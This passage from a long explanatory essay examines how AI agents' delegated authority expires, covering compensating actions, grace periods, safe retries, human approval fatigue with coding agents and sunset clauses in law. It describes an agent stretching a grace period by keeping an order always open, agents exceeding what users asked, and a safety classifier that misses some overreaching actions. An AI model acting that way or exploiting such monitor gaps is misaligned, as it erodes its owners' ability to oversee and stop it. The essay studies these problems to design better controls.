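A refund is also an action, so the payment company will refuse it after 3:00 PM if it depends on the lapsed grant. Zhu and Chen's team treat compensation as a separate operation that needs its own permission. Waghmare and Sufi likewise count an action as exactly reversible only if the party undoing it already has authority to restore the old state. A saga's guarantee therefore fails if the authority for its compensating actions ends along with the authority for its other actions.

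The shop could solve this with a second, narrower grant that lasts longer. For the lamp order, it might allow only the following until 3:15:

- ship one lamp to the address on this order, if nobody has shipped it already; or
- refund up to $80 to the card that paid, and release the lamp;
- check the status of this order with the warehouse, the payment company and the courier.

This grant would not allow new charges. An attacker who stole it could annoy the customer but would gain little, since the money can go only to the original card and the lamp only to the original address.

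Somebody has to create the second grant before the agent needs it. Garcia-Molina and Salem have the system store the code for a compensating action before the original transaction takes effect, so that a crash can't leave a charge with no means of refunding it. Bhatia and Neuman would likewise have the issuer write the remedy into the capability token when creating it, because an agent at another company never sees the original plan and may receive only the token. They point out that macaroons and other common tokens don't record any remedy. Since a macaroon's holder can't extend it, the service would also have to issue the longer-lasting grant separately.

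The agent doesn't have to hold the second grant itself. If the owner let the main grant lapse because an attacker had taken over the agent, the agent shouldn't be issuing refunds. A small, ordinary program could hold it instead and finish or undo each order by fixed rules.

Those rules must also settle whether to finish the task or undo it. Finishing is probably the better default for the lamp sale, because the customer has paid and the shop agreed to the sale while the grant was valid. In the migration, undoing a half-finished switch of customers may be safer, provided the old system still has everything it needs. The owner can choose a default for each kind of task when issuing the grant.

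Some losses, like the deposit on the apartment, have no remedy that could be written into a token. In these cases, Bhatia and Neuman would let the user decide before the software stops the work, based on a short summary of what the agent has completed, what the software has undone, what is pending and what nobody can reverse. They acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline. An owner who has gone silent usually won't respond, so a default is still necessary.

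They also worry that easy undoing will make developers careless. If a refund costs almost nothing, a developer may let the agent guess what a customer wants instead of asking. They would record every undone action against the agent's reputation, even when no harm remains. They call the worry a hypothesis and have not measured the effect, and nobody has yet tested the design they propose.

### What a grace period should allow

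A second grant of this kind is one form of grace period, like Chubby's. A grace period for the shop could allow various things, and each choice lengthens the overrun window for different actions. Suppose it lasts 15 minutes:

| What the grace period allows | In the shop | What continues until 3:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Take and process new orders | All the agent's powers |
| Finishing | Ship lamps that customers have paid for | Shipments for orders open at 3:00 |
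| Undoing | Refund money and release lamps | Refunds and releases for those orders |
| Reading | Check what happened to each order | Access to information, but no changes |

If the shop gets four orders a minute at $80 each, a 15-minute grace period that covers everything lets the agent take 60 new orders, worth $4,800, after its authority was meant to end at 3:00. In effect, the grant ends at 3:15 instead, when the same problem arises. If the grace period covers only finishing or undoing, it applies to the few orders that were open at 3:00.

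Read-only access is often the first thing needed, since nobody can choose between a shipment and a refund without knowing whether the charge went through. It still carries a risk, because an agent that can read customer records can also disclose them, and nobody can undo a disclosure. The shop should limit this access to the status of the open orders.

An agent could stretch a grace period by always being in the middle of a task. For example, if the rule let it continue until it had finished its current order, an agent that always had an order open would never lose its authority. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade the rule, because a busy shop nearly always has an order open. An agent could also prolong a single order by adding items to it.

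The resource can prevent this by enforcing a fixed time limit, counted from the end of the grant and not from the start of the latest step. The payment company would list the orders open at 3:00, add none later, and refuse even refunds after 3:15 by its own clock. The courier and the warehouse would each have to apply the same limit.

The agent could still open 200 orders at 2:59 and have 15 more minutes to complete them all. To prevent that, the payment company could limit the number of open orders, or apply the start rule itself and refuse new charges from 2:58:33, which is 87 seconds before the end.

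A firm cap will sometimes strand an order again. If the courier's system is down until four o'clock, neither finishing nor cancelling the shipment will work in time, and an outage like the one at AWS would outlast any cap measured in minutes. Compensating actions can also fail because of bugs, and repeating them may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative version of the code ready or asking a person to repair it, which they call inelegant but practical. The customer still has no lamp during the wait, but other orders can continue because a saga holds no locks while it waits.

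### Saved progress and safe retries

Whoever takes over the order needs to know what has already happened. The agent should save its progress somewhere outside itself before each request and after each reply. The record for the lamp might read: one lamp reserved, charge of $80 sent at 2:59:20, no reply yet, shipment not ordered. Without the entry at 2:59:20, the next person or program might think the agent had never tried to charge the card.

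The missing reply is still a problem, because sending the charge again might take another $80. An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A payment company can make charges idempotent by accepting a unique key with each one. If it receives the same key again, it returns the original result and doesn't charge the card.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Agents attempted each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the service made the change but its reply never arrived. The main study covered 2,880 such pairs across 12 tasks. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

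Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. Attaching a key to every change only reduced this to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services checked the keys. On those three, agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for renewing a subscription and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. The main study used two small, fairly old models, but a more capable model can't make a service check keys, and Sah and colleagues report a similar gap with newer commercial models.

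Keys also expire. Suppose the payment company remembers each key for 24 hours, and the owner renews the grant after a weekend away. If the agent then retries Friday's charge with Friday's key, the company treats the charge as new and may bill the customer twice. After a long lapse, the agent should look for the old charge and check that the customer still wants the lamp before retrying. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks for outdated assumptions like these before it commits a step, which ordinary saga tools don't do.

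### Transaction systems for agents

Several research groups have adapted sagas for language-model agents. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each step of a plan with a compensating action, and records what each step did and which later steps depend on it. If an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a train, and the next booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on planning problems such as coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. Working alone, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM uses separate agents to check for such errors. These case studies tested planning, so they provide little evidence about whether real refunds and cancellations would go through.

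Later systems differ mainly in when they work out how to undo an action. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions its agents have taken, and an "Undo Agent" reverses them. *POLAR* looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, and Waghmare and Sufi report that it rejects actions that don't score high enough for reversibility. *Cordon* (2026) holds back irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task, much as the shop might hold back its confirmation email, and it ties the agent's delegated authority to that task. It reports fewer failures involving irreversible effects, but also a modest added delay and more requests for approval.

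Finding the right compensating action can itself be difficult. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has to identify both the tool that reverses each action and the inputs that tool needs. To refund the lamp, the shop may need the payment company's reference number for the charge. If the reply containing the number never arrived, the shop has to look it up first, which again requires permission to read.

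Zhu and Chen's team tested whether agents choose sensible next steps after an interruption. They gave two small models 29 situations each, including lost replies, expired keys and compensation with an uncertain result. In every run, separate software blocked unsafe actions. Agents that saw only the available evidence reached a provably safe completion in 9 of 58 runs. When a planning program also recommended the next step, they did so in 30 of 58.

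This work may not need a language model. In a related test that didn't use one, the planning program completed 28 of 37 situations, and so did each of three simpler methods. That supports giving the shop's second grant to an ordinary program. But the situations were invented, and every method received a list of everything that might have happened at each service, which a real courier wouldn't provide.

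Even less research covers what happens to unfinished work when authority lapses. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. It found none that measured how well an agent's outside effects could be rolled back after its authority lapsed.

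## Whether people who renew a permission are still deciding

The shop's owner could avoid leaving any more orders half-finished by renewing the agent's permission every time it asks, but the renewals would no longer show that the owner had thought about whether to renew. This is the main objection to relying on people to renew. A renewal catches a mistake only if the person would sometimes refuse, and someone who has agreed forty times in a row may no longer read the requests.

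The objection is weaker when the owner has disappeared. If the migration's owner had approved every request without reading it, the agent's authority would still have ended on day four, because an owner who is too ill to work doesn't approve requests. Careless renewal mainly removes the protection against changes that somebody has to notice, such as the lawsuit.

### The 90-day rule in open banking

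Open banking is the closest thing to a large trial of renewal. It lets people connect an outside app to their bank accounts, for example to see several accounts in one place or to keep a business's books. EU law requires *strong customer authentication* when someone looks at a payment account online, which means they must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. From September 2019, banks could skip this step for apps that read only the balance and recent transactions, as long as the customer authenticated at the first connection and at least every 90 days after that. The app lost access if the customer didn't authenticate again in time.

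Many customers didn't renew access. The FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (2021), a policy statement from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, cites a trade association's report that apps were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark. It also cites a trade association's finding that between 35% and 87% of customers stopped using the services because of the renewal requirement. An earlier FCA consultation paper mentions one app provider that lost over 40% of its customers, although almost all its customers were satisfied with the service.

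The burden was real, although these figures have wide ranges and come from an industry that wanted the rule changed. A customer with accounts at five banks had to authenticate about 20 times a year, often on different days, because each bank counted its own 90 days. According to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), some banks asked more often than every 90 days, and others asked at every access. An app that updated a company's books overnight couldn't work with a bank that required the customer to be present each time.

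Losing the connection could also do harm. The FCA worried that people would make decisions based on out-of-date figures. One provider told it that three-quarters of the businesses using its service could be at risk of running short of cash.

### How regulators changed the rule

The FCA separated checking who the customer is from checking what the customer wants. The bank still authenticates the customer when the app first connects. After that, the app asks the customer at least every 90 days whether it may go on collecting data, and the bank no longer has to ask for a login. One answer can cover accounts at several banks if the app names each of them. An accountant can answer for a client who has authorized it.

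The FCA kept the lapse because some customers forget about an app and keep sharing data without realizing it. Several app providers proposed that continued use, or a failure to opt out, should count as consent, but the FCA insisted on an explicit answer. An app that doesn't get one must stop collecting data in the background, though it can start again if the customer agrees later. The change took effect on 26 March 2022, but Phillips-Jones, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the FCA would not object if apps waited until 30 September to start asking.

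The new arrangement is easier for customers, but the company that asks them to renew is the one that benefits if they say yes. The app doesn't have to tell the bank how the customer answered. Some banks wanted to be involved so they could protect customers from fraud, while some app providers feared that banks would use that role to shut them out. One respondent to the consultation also warned that dropping the bank's login could make economic abuse easier, though they thought the changes unlikely to harm women overall. A controlling partner who had set up the connection might be able to keep confirming it in the app without facing the bank's checks again.

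The EU kept the bank's login but made it less frequent. The EBA proposed requiring banks to let an app keep its access for 180 days between logins, unless they had good evidence of fraud or unauthorized access. Its consultation drew 1,278 responses. Some wanted to keep the interval at 90 days, others wanted a year or more, and others wanted no renewal at all. The EBA said it couldn't abolish renewal because the underlying directive requires authentication, and only legislators could change that. It defended 180 days as a balance between security and competition. The European Commission then based its change to the law on the EBA's draft.

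The EBA also considered making customers log in on the day the new rules began. It decided against this partly because people who had just logged in might not understand why they had to do it again, and might lose their connections by accident.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) chose a longer term. Its October 2024 rule allowed an app to collect a customer's data for at most a year before it needed a new authorization. That limit is not in force. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it, so the first compliance deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that a new proposal, not yet public, had gone to the White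 House for review. Ward (2026), in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, still called the rewrite "forthcoming" on 1 September. The new rule may not keep the one-year limit.

### Customers who left and customers who forgot

A loss of 40% could mean that the rule worked very well or very badly. The lapse may have stopped the app from needlessly collecting data from customers who no longer wanted it, or it may have cut off customers who valued the app but missed the deadline.

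The best clue comes from the provider with the satisfied customers. Suppose it had 1,000 customers, 950 of them satisfied, and lost 400. Even if all 50 dissatisfied customers left, the other 350 who left were satisfied, so dissatisfaction can explain at most an eighth of the loss.

Some of the 350 people may not have forgotten. A satisfied customer may have connected an app to support one mortgage application and had no further use for it. Another may have liked the app, but not enough to find a password and wait for a code. The provider's figure may also overstate satisfaction, if it came from a survey answered mostly by keen customers. Forgetfulness and inconvenience probably explain a large part of the loss, but nobody can work out the share from these numbers.

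A provider could find out how many of these customers still wanted the service by offering them an easy way to reconnect. Suppose 200 of the 400 came back within a week of a reminder that took one tap to answer. Those 200 evidently wanted the service, and the original request had either failed to reach them or been too much trouble to answer. The British rule makes this count easier, because an app can resume access as soon as the customer agrees.

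The figures are even less informative about the customers who stayed. They made the effort to log in, but this only proved who they were, and they could do it while thinking about something else. Requiring an agent's owner to type a password would likewise make it harder for a thief to renew the grant, but the owner may still renew it without considering whether the work should continue.

### Approving what a coding agent does

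Some of the most direct evidence on repeated approval of AI agents comes from Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%.

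A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Telling whether users are careful requires knowing how they respond to commands they should refuse.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 professional testers whom a research company had hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

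Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have got through more requests before the dangerous one appeared. The early figure is more troubling, because testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands before much fatigue could have set in. Asking less often would not by itself have made them careful.

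The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The owner of a customer database would presumably look more closely at a request to delete it. Anthropic was also comparing human review with a product it had decided to make the default. People probably refuse more often in real work, but the experiment doesn't show how much more often.

Many users avoid the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users have done what the migration's owner did with the renewal script. Anthropic found that the share of users with advance-approval rules was growing by about five percentage points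 every five weeks.

### How inattention prolongs a mistake

The earlier model of how long a grant should last assumed that the owner notices a problem at the first renewal after it arises. Suppose instead that the owner notices it with probability d at each renewal. On average, the first renewal comes half a term after the problem starts, and the owner then misses it 1/d − 1 times before noticing. With a term of T hours, the agent therefore continues for an average of

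T(1/d − 1/2)

hours after it should have stopped. Using the testers' rates for d gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Chance of noticing at each renewal | Five-hour term | Two-day term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 50% | 7.5 hours | 72 hours |
| 17% | 27 hours | 258 hours |
| 5% | 98 hours | 936 hours |

If an owner renewing a permission every five hours noticed a mistake at only 5% of renewals, the mistake would last about four days on average. With a two-day term, it would end sooner if the owner noticed it at 40% or more of renewals. The shorter term is better only if it doesn't lead people to pay much less attention.

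The testers' rates may not carry over to renewals, which would come hours apart rather than seconds or minutes apart. The formula also treats each renewal as an independent chance to notice a mistake. An owner who overlooked the lawsuit on Monday because nobody had mentioned it will probably overlook it on Tuesday for the same reason, and the mistake will last longer than the table suggests.

### Security warnings and access reviews

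People heed some repeated warnings much more than others. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published measurements of more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through about 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. One likely reason is that certificate warnings often appeared on safe sites, so users learned to expect false alarms. Requests to renew an agent's grant have the same problem if the right answer is almost always yes.

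In a three-week field experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues, people installing apps on their phones heeded warnings about the apps' permissions less and less as they grew used to them. Their attention fell more slowly when the warnings looked different each time.

Companies face a similar problem when they ask managers to recertify their staff's access to files and software. A manager with 12 staff, each with 40 permissions, would need 80 minutes to make all 480 decisions at ten seconds each, but can approve the whole list with one click. The manager also has an incentive to approve, because removing a permission that somebody needs brings an immediate complaint, while leaving an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect. There are few good measurements of how often managers approve in bulk, so the case that they do it out of habit depends more on these incentives than on data.

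### A pedal that stayed down

Even a signal meant only to show that a person is present can fail. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing seven people, including the driver. It was travelling at about 117 kilometres an hour where the limit was 60. The train had a dead-man's pedal, but the official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in place. A guard on the train could have applied the emergency brake but didn't.

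The pedal's designers assumed that only an alert driver could hold it in position. An agent's owner can undermine a renewal system in the same way without meaning to. The owner may have saved the password in a browser, or may have a second agent that answers routine email and approves renewal requests along with meeting invitations. Renewals would then continue while the owner was in hospital, and the company would lose its protection against the owner's absence as well as against changed circumstances.

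The equivalent of a railway's vigilance device would be a question with a different answer each time, sent to a device the owner's software can't operate. But a question that can be answered by, say, copying a number proves only that someone is awake and doesn't make them think about the work.

### Making people look again

One remedy is to ask less often. In the summer of 2024, test versions of Apple's macOS Sequoia asked users every week whether apps that could record their screens should keep that permission. Before the system's release, Apple responded to complaints by making the requests monthly. Users now get 12 requests a year for each app instead of 52, but that doesn't show that they read each one more carefully.

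npm, a service owned by GitHub that distributes JavaScript software, shortened its terms in 2025 after attackers had used stolen credentials to publish malicious code. New tokens for publishing software now last seven days by default and 90 at most. GitHub also encourages developers to use a system that issues a fresh credential for each release, which saves them from replacing tokens by hand. Both changes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but in the second a machine does the renewing, so it no longer asks anyone whether the arrangement should continue.

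Anthropic's figures give some reason to make each request cover more work, as well as asking less often. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a particular command, so people seem to read plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous step.

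Software can make requests rarer by handling the routine ones. Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a second AI model, which blocks those it judges dangerous or outside what the user authorized. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so having both would have raised the total to 943. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, so a person who had to look only at blocked actions would see about four false alarms in every thousand actions.

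But this software can't determine whether the principal still wants the work. It evaluates an action using the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it could reasonably allow the migration agent to delete the old database, as the owner had asked on day one. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested the software on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, and the software missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

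People who do review need to know what has changed. A useful renewal request for the migration would list the systems the agent had used since the last renewal, the money it had spent and anything irreversible it would do in the next term. The permission service should compile the list from its own records, since an agent's own report could be slanted toward renewal. In research on access reviews, Pooya Jaferian and colleagues built a screen that showed an employee's permissions alongside information about the employee's job and past changes to their access. Reviewers testing it were faster than with existing systems in five of seven scenarios, but more accurate in only one. Showing the context seems to save time more reliably than it improves decisions.

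The request could also replace the single "Renew" button with separate unticked boxes for copying, switching customers over and deleting the old database. Permission for each step would lapse unless the owner ticked its box, so even an owner in a hurry would have to select the deletion separately. This resembles the FCA's requirement that an app name each account covered by a customer's answer. There is little evidence on whether this would work for agents, and some owners would no doubt learn to tick all three boxes without reading them.

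A company could rotate the people who renew permissions so that nobody sees the same request fifty times. A new reviewer is less likely to act out of habit but also knows less about the work. If reviewers behave like the testers, being new to a request would by itself raise the chance of catching a dangerous one from 5% to 17%, so most would still be missed. Rotation would help more if each new reviewer received a good summary, but nobody seems to have tested that combination on agents.

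Whichever remedy a company chooses, it can check the result by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally send owners a request they should refuse, such as one to renew access to a system the project never used, and make sure that approving it had no effect. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the pictures they examine. Suppose a company sent one such request to each of 200 owners, and only 30 refused. With a two-day term, that 15% refusal rate would let a mistake continue for about twelve days on average, longer than the whole migration.

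## What legislatures did with powers that expire

A company could run that test in a few weeks, but it wouldn't show what happens when people renew the same authority for decades. Legislatures have that experience because they have long passed *sunset clauses*, which end a law or power on a set date unless somebody extends it.

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation should bind the next, and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. Madison replied that if nobody objects to a law, the people have tacitly consented to it. He also worried that rights and property would be in doubt whenever a law was about to expire. The two main arguments for letting an agent's authority last until somebody revokes it are still that silence can count as consent and that a lapse does damage.

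### Shifting the burden of inertia

In the United States, a new law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. A permanent power therefore stays in force if any one of them does not agree to repeal it, while a power with a sunset clause lapses if any one of them does not agree to renew it. Lawyers say a sunset clause shifts the burden of inertia onto those who want the power to continue.

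Supporters also expect legislators to know more at the deadline than they did when they passed the law. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made this argument for temporary legislation in 2007. Legislators who act in a crisis know little about the threat or how officials will use the new powers, and an end date makes them reconsider those powers later. The migration's owner also knew little on day one, before anyone had heard of the lawsuit.

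Neither benefit is worth much if the wrong person does the renewing.

### Emergencies that the president renews

A president who declares a national emergency can use powers in many statutes, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. In the early 1970s, the Senate set up a committee to study ending a 1950 emergency, the only one it knew to be in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found three others in force, including one declared over a post office strike.

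Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days. The notice can be very short. In the 2024 notice continuing the September 11 emergency, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, the president's stated reason is that the terrorist threat continues.

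The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and a few others are hard to classify. Twelve of the 47 were more than 20 years old. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but presidents have kept the emergency in force to maintain measures against Iran, renewing it for the 46th time in November 2025.

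Some emergencies did lapse. No president seems to have ended or continued the one that Barack Obama declared over swine flu in 2009, so it would have expired after a year. Expiry is good at ending forgotten authority like this because no one has to remember it.

A second Iran emergency, declared in March 1995, may have lapsed by accident. Obama renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next notice came in March 2018. The Brennan Center counts the year from the January notice and concludes that the emergency "technically lapsed" for two months. A government lawyer could answer that the year ran from the March anniversary. The online shop faces the same ambiguity when its owner renews a grant early. The sanctions seem to have continued as usual, and no system was checking the date each time a bank refused an Iranian payment.

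### The six-month review

The 1976 Act was also meant to involve Congress. Its text, published by govinfo, requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on whether to end each emergency at least once every six months. During the debate, Representative Romano Mazzoli said members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

The National Emergencies Act requires each house of Congress to consider a vote every six months on ending each emergency, but this requirement didn't work. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee, whose chairman had helped to write the Act, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 and decided each time that no vote was necessary. The next public record of any such discussion dates from 2005–06. Congress now treats the clause as allowing a vote rather than requiring it to consider one.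 With 47 emergencies in force, a literal reading would have each house considering 94 votes a year, but the main problem is that an emergency continues even if Congress skips the review.

Congress can still revoke an emergency, but this has become harder. Originally, the two houses could do it by a vote that the president couldn't veto. Dayton (2023), in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, told a House subcommittee that the Supreme Court broke this system in 1983, when it ruled that Congress couldn't overrule the executive by such votes. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019, it passed two resolutions to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, had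 become law.

The US president can renew a national emergency with a short notice, while opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to stop it. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, proposes that an emergency end after a year unless Congress votes to renew it, and that the president be required to report how the powers were used.

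### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Some surveillance laws expire unless Congress itself renews them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism investigations. It was one of 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave section 215 a new end date, which it extended several times.

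Members of Congress often didn't know what they were renewing. The National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. Before the 2011 renewal, the executive branch had sent Congress a classified summary of the programme, but the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House.

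But at the next deadline, in 2015, the power lapsed on 1 June, and the following day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. Because of the deadline, opponents only had to block the renewal. They might have won that change without a deadline, but they would have needed majorities in both houses to pass it on its own.

Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had voted to renew it a few days earlier, but the Senate didn't pass its own amended version until May. The two houses never agreed on the same text, and Trump threatened a veto. The FBI could still use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before the lapse, an exception similar to the shop's grace period for orders already open.

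### Section 702 and the deadline of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets US agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies don't need a warrant for each target. They also receive messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search these. Congress renews the power every few years, and a special court approves the agencies' procedures once a year.

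In 2026, Congress couldn't agree on a renewal of Section 702, a US government surveillance program. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) and Michigan Public (2026) covered the April votes. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* and LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* cover the June votes.

| Date | Proposed renewal | Result |
|---|---|---|
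| Mid-April | Five years | Failed in the House |
| Mid-April | 18 months | Failed in the House |
| 17 April | Until 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years | House passed it, 235–191 |
| 30 April | Until June | Passed (261–111 in the House) |
| 5 June | The House's three-year bill | Senate refused to take it up, 47–52 |
| 11 June | A further short extension | House rejected it, 198–218 |

The two short extensions gave members more time but no new information. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual". The final vote was also about the choice of acting intelligence director. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that the parties had been close to a deal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official without national security experience, for the post. Democrats then withdrew their support.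 That was arguably a good reason to hesitate, because how dangerous a power is depends on who is in charge of it.

The power lapsed on 12 June, and very little changed. Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Congress had prepared for this in an earlier renewal by letting the court's yearly approval outlast the law. The court had given its latest approval in March, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse. In an agent system, this would be like letting a subagent's permission outlast the controlling agent's, which Tallam's design forbids.

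People disagreed about how safe the arrangement was. Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, expected companies to challenge their orders in court and thought collection might stop for a time. Elizabeth Goitein, a privacy advocate, said in WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that the court would settle any challenge quickly, and that a company refusing to comply risked a fine of $250,000 a day. The evidence so far supports her view. In November, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began to refuse.

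The long grace period also removed the urgency. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry. By November, some supporters hoped to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which would force members to reject the whole bill if they wanted to reject the surveillance (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants the FBI to get a warrant before it reads Americans' messages, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

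Congress was again missing information. According to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the court objected in March to software filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. It still approved another year of surveillance. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed in September, but the ruling was still unpublished when officials were pressing for renewal. Meanwhile, the FBI's director told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. An opinion piece, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that agencies didn't log the filtered searches as searches, so audits would have missed them.

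### The UK's Coronavirus Act

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 had both a regular review and an expiry date. Parliament passed it in less than a week in March 2020, and the Commons approved it without a formal vote. Most of its temporary powers were to end after two years, although ministers could extend them by up to six months. Under pressure from MPs, the government also agreed to a Commons vote every six months on whether the powers should continue.

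The House of Commons approved the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers each time they came up for renewal, by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote that October. The first debate lasted 90 minutes. MPs had to accept or reject the powers as a whole, so a member who objected to one could remove it only by also voting against sick pay and remote court hearings. When the Commons voted to continue the powers in March 2021, prosecutors had already found that every charge they reviewed under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people was wrong.

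Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022. Ministers had already dropped some powers, and they briefly extended a few others, mainly for the courts. None of the six-monthly votes ended the Act, but the two-year limit did so without anyone having to win a vote. This gives some support for setting a maximum life on an agent's grant of authority, as well as requiring regular renewals.

However, ministers imposed England's lockdowns mainly through regulations under a permanent public health law from 1984, so the Act's end date didn't cover the most severe restrictions. A sunset clause limits officials only if they can't get the same power from another source.

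### Whether sunset clauses restrain power

Critics argue that a sunset clause can help a harsh law pass, because legislators who would reject a permanent power will accept a temporary one, and that renewal then becomes routine. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and originally needed renewal every six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. In Australia, a 2003 law with a three-year sunset let the intelligence service detain people for questioning. The service never used the power, but Australia's parliament extended it repeatedly before repealing it in 2020.

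Scholars have mostly studied laws that expire case by case. In 2010, John Finn doubted that sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws had led to much real deliberation. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams were similarly critical of Australia's sunset clauses in 2012, but Sofia Ranchordás defended temporary laws in a 2014 book as a way for legislators to learn. None of them could compare a law with the same law passed without an end date, so their evidence can't show whether sunset clauses reduce the use of harsh powers overall.

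A little arithmetic with invented figures shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a permanent power has a chance p of passing and would last L years, while a temporary one has a chance q of passing, lasts T years at a time, and wins each renewal with probability r. The expected number of years in force is

pL for the permanent power, and qT/(1 − r) for the temporary one.

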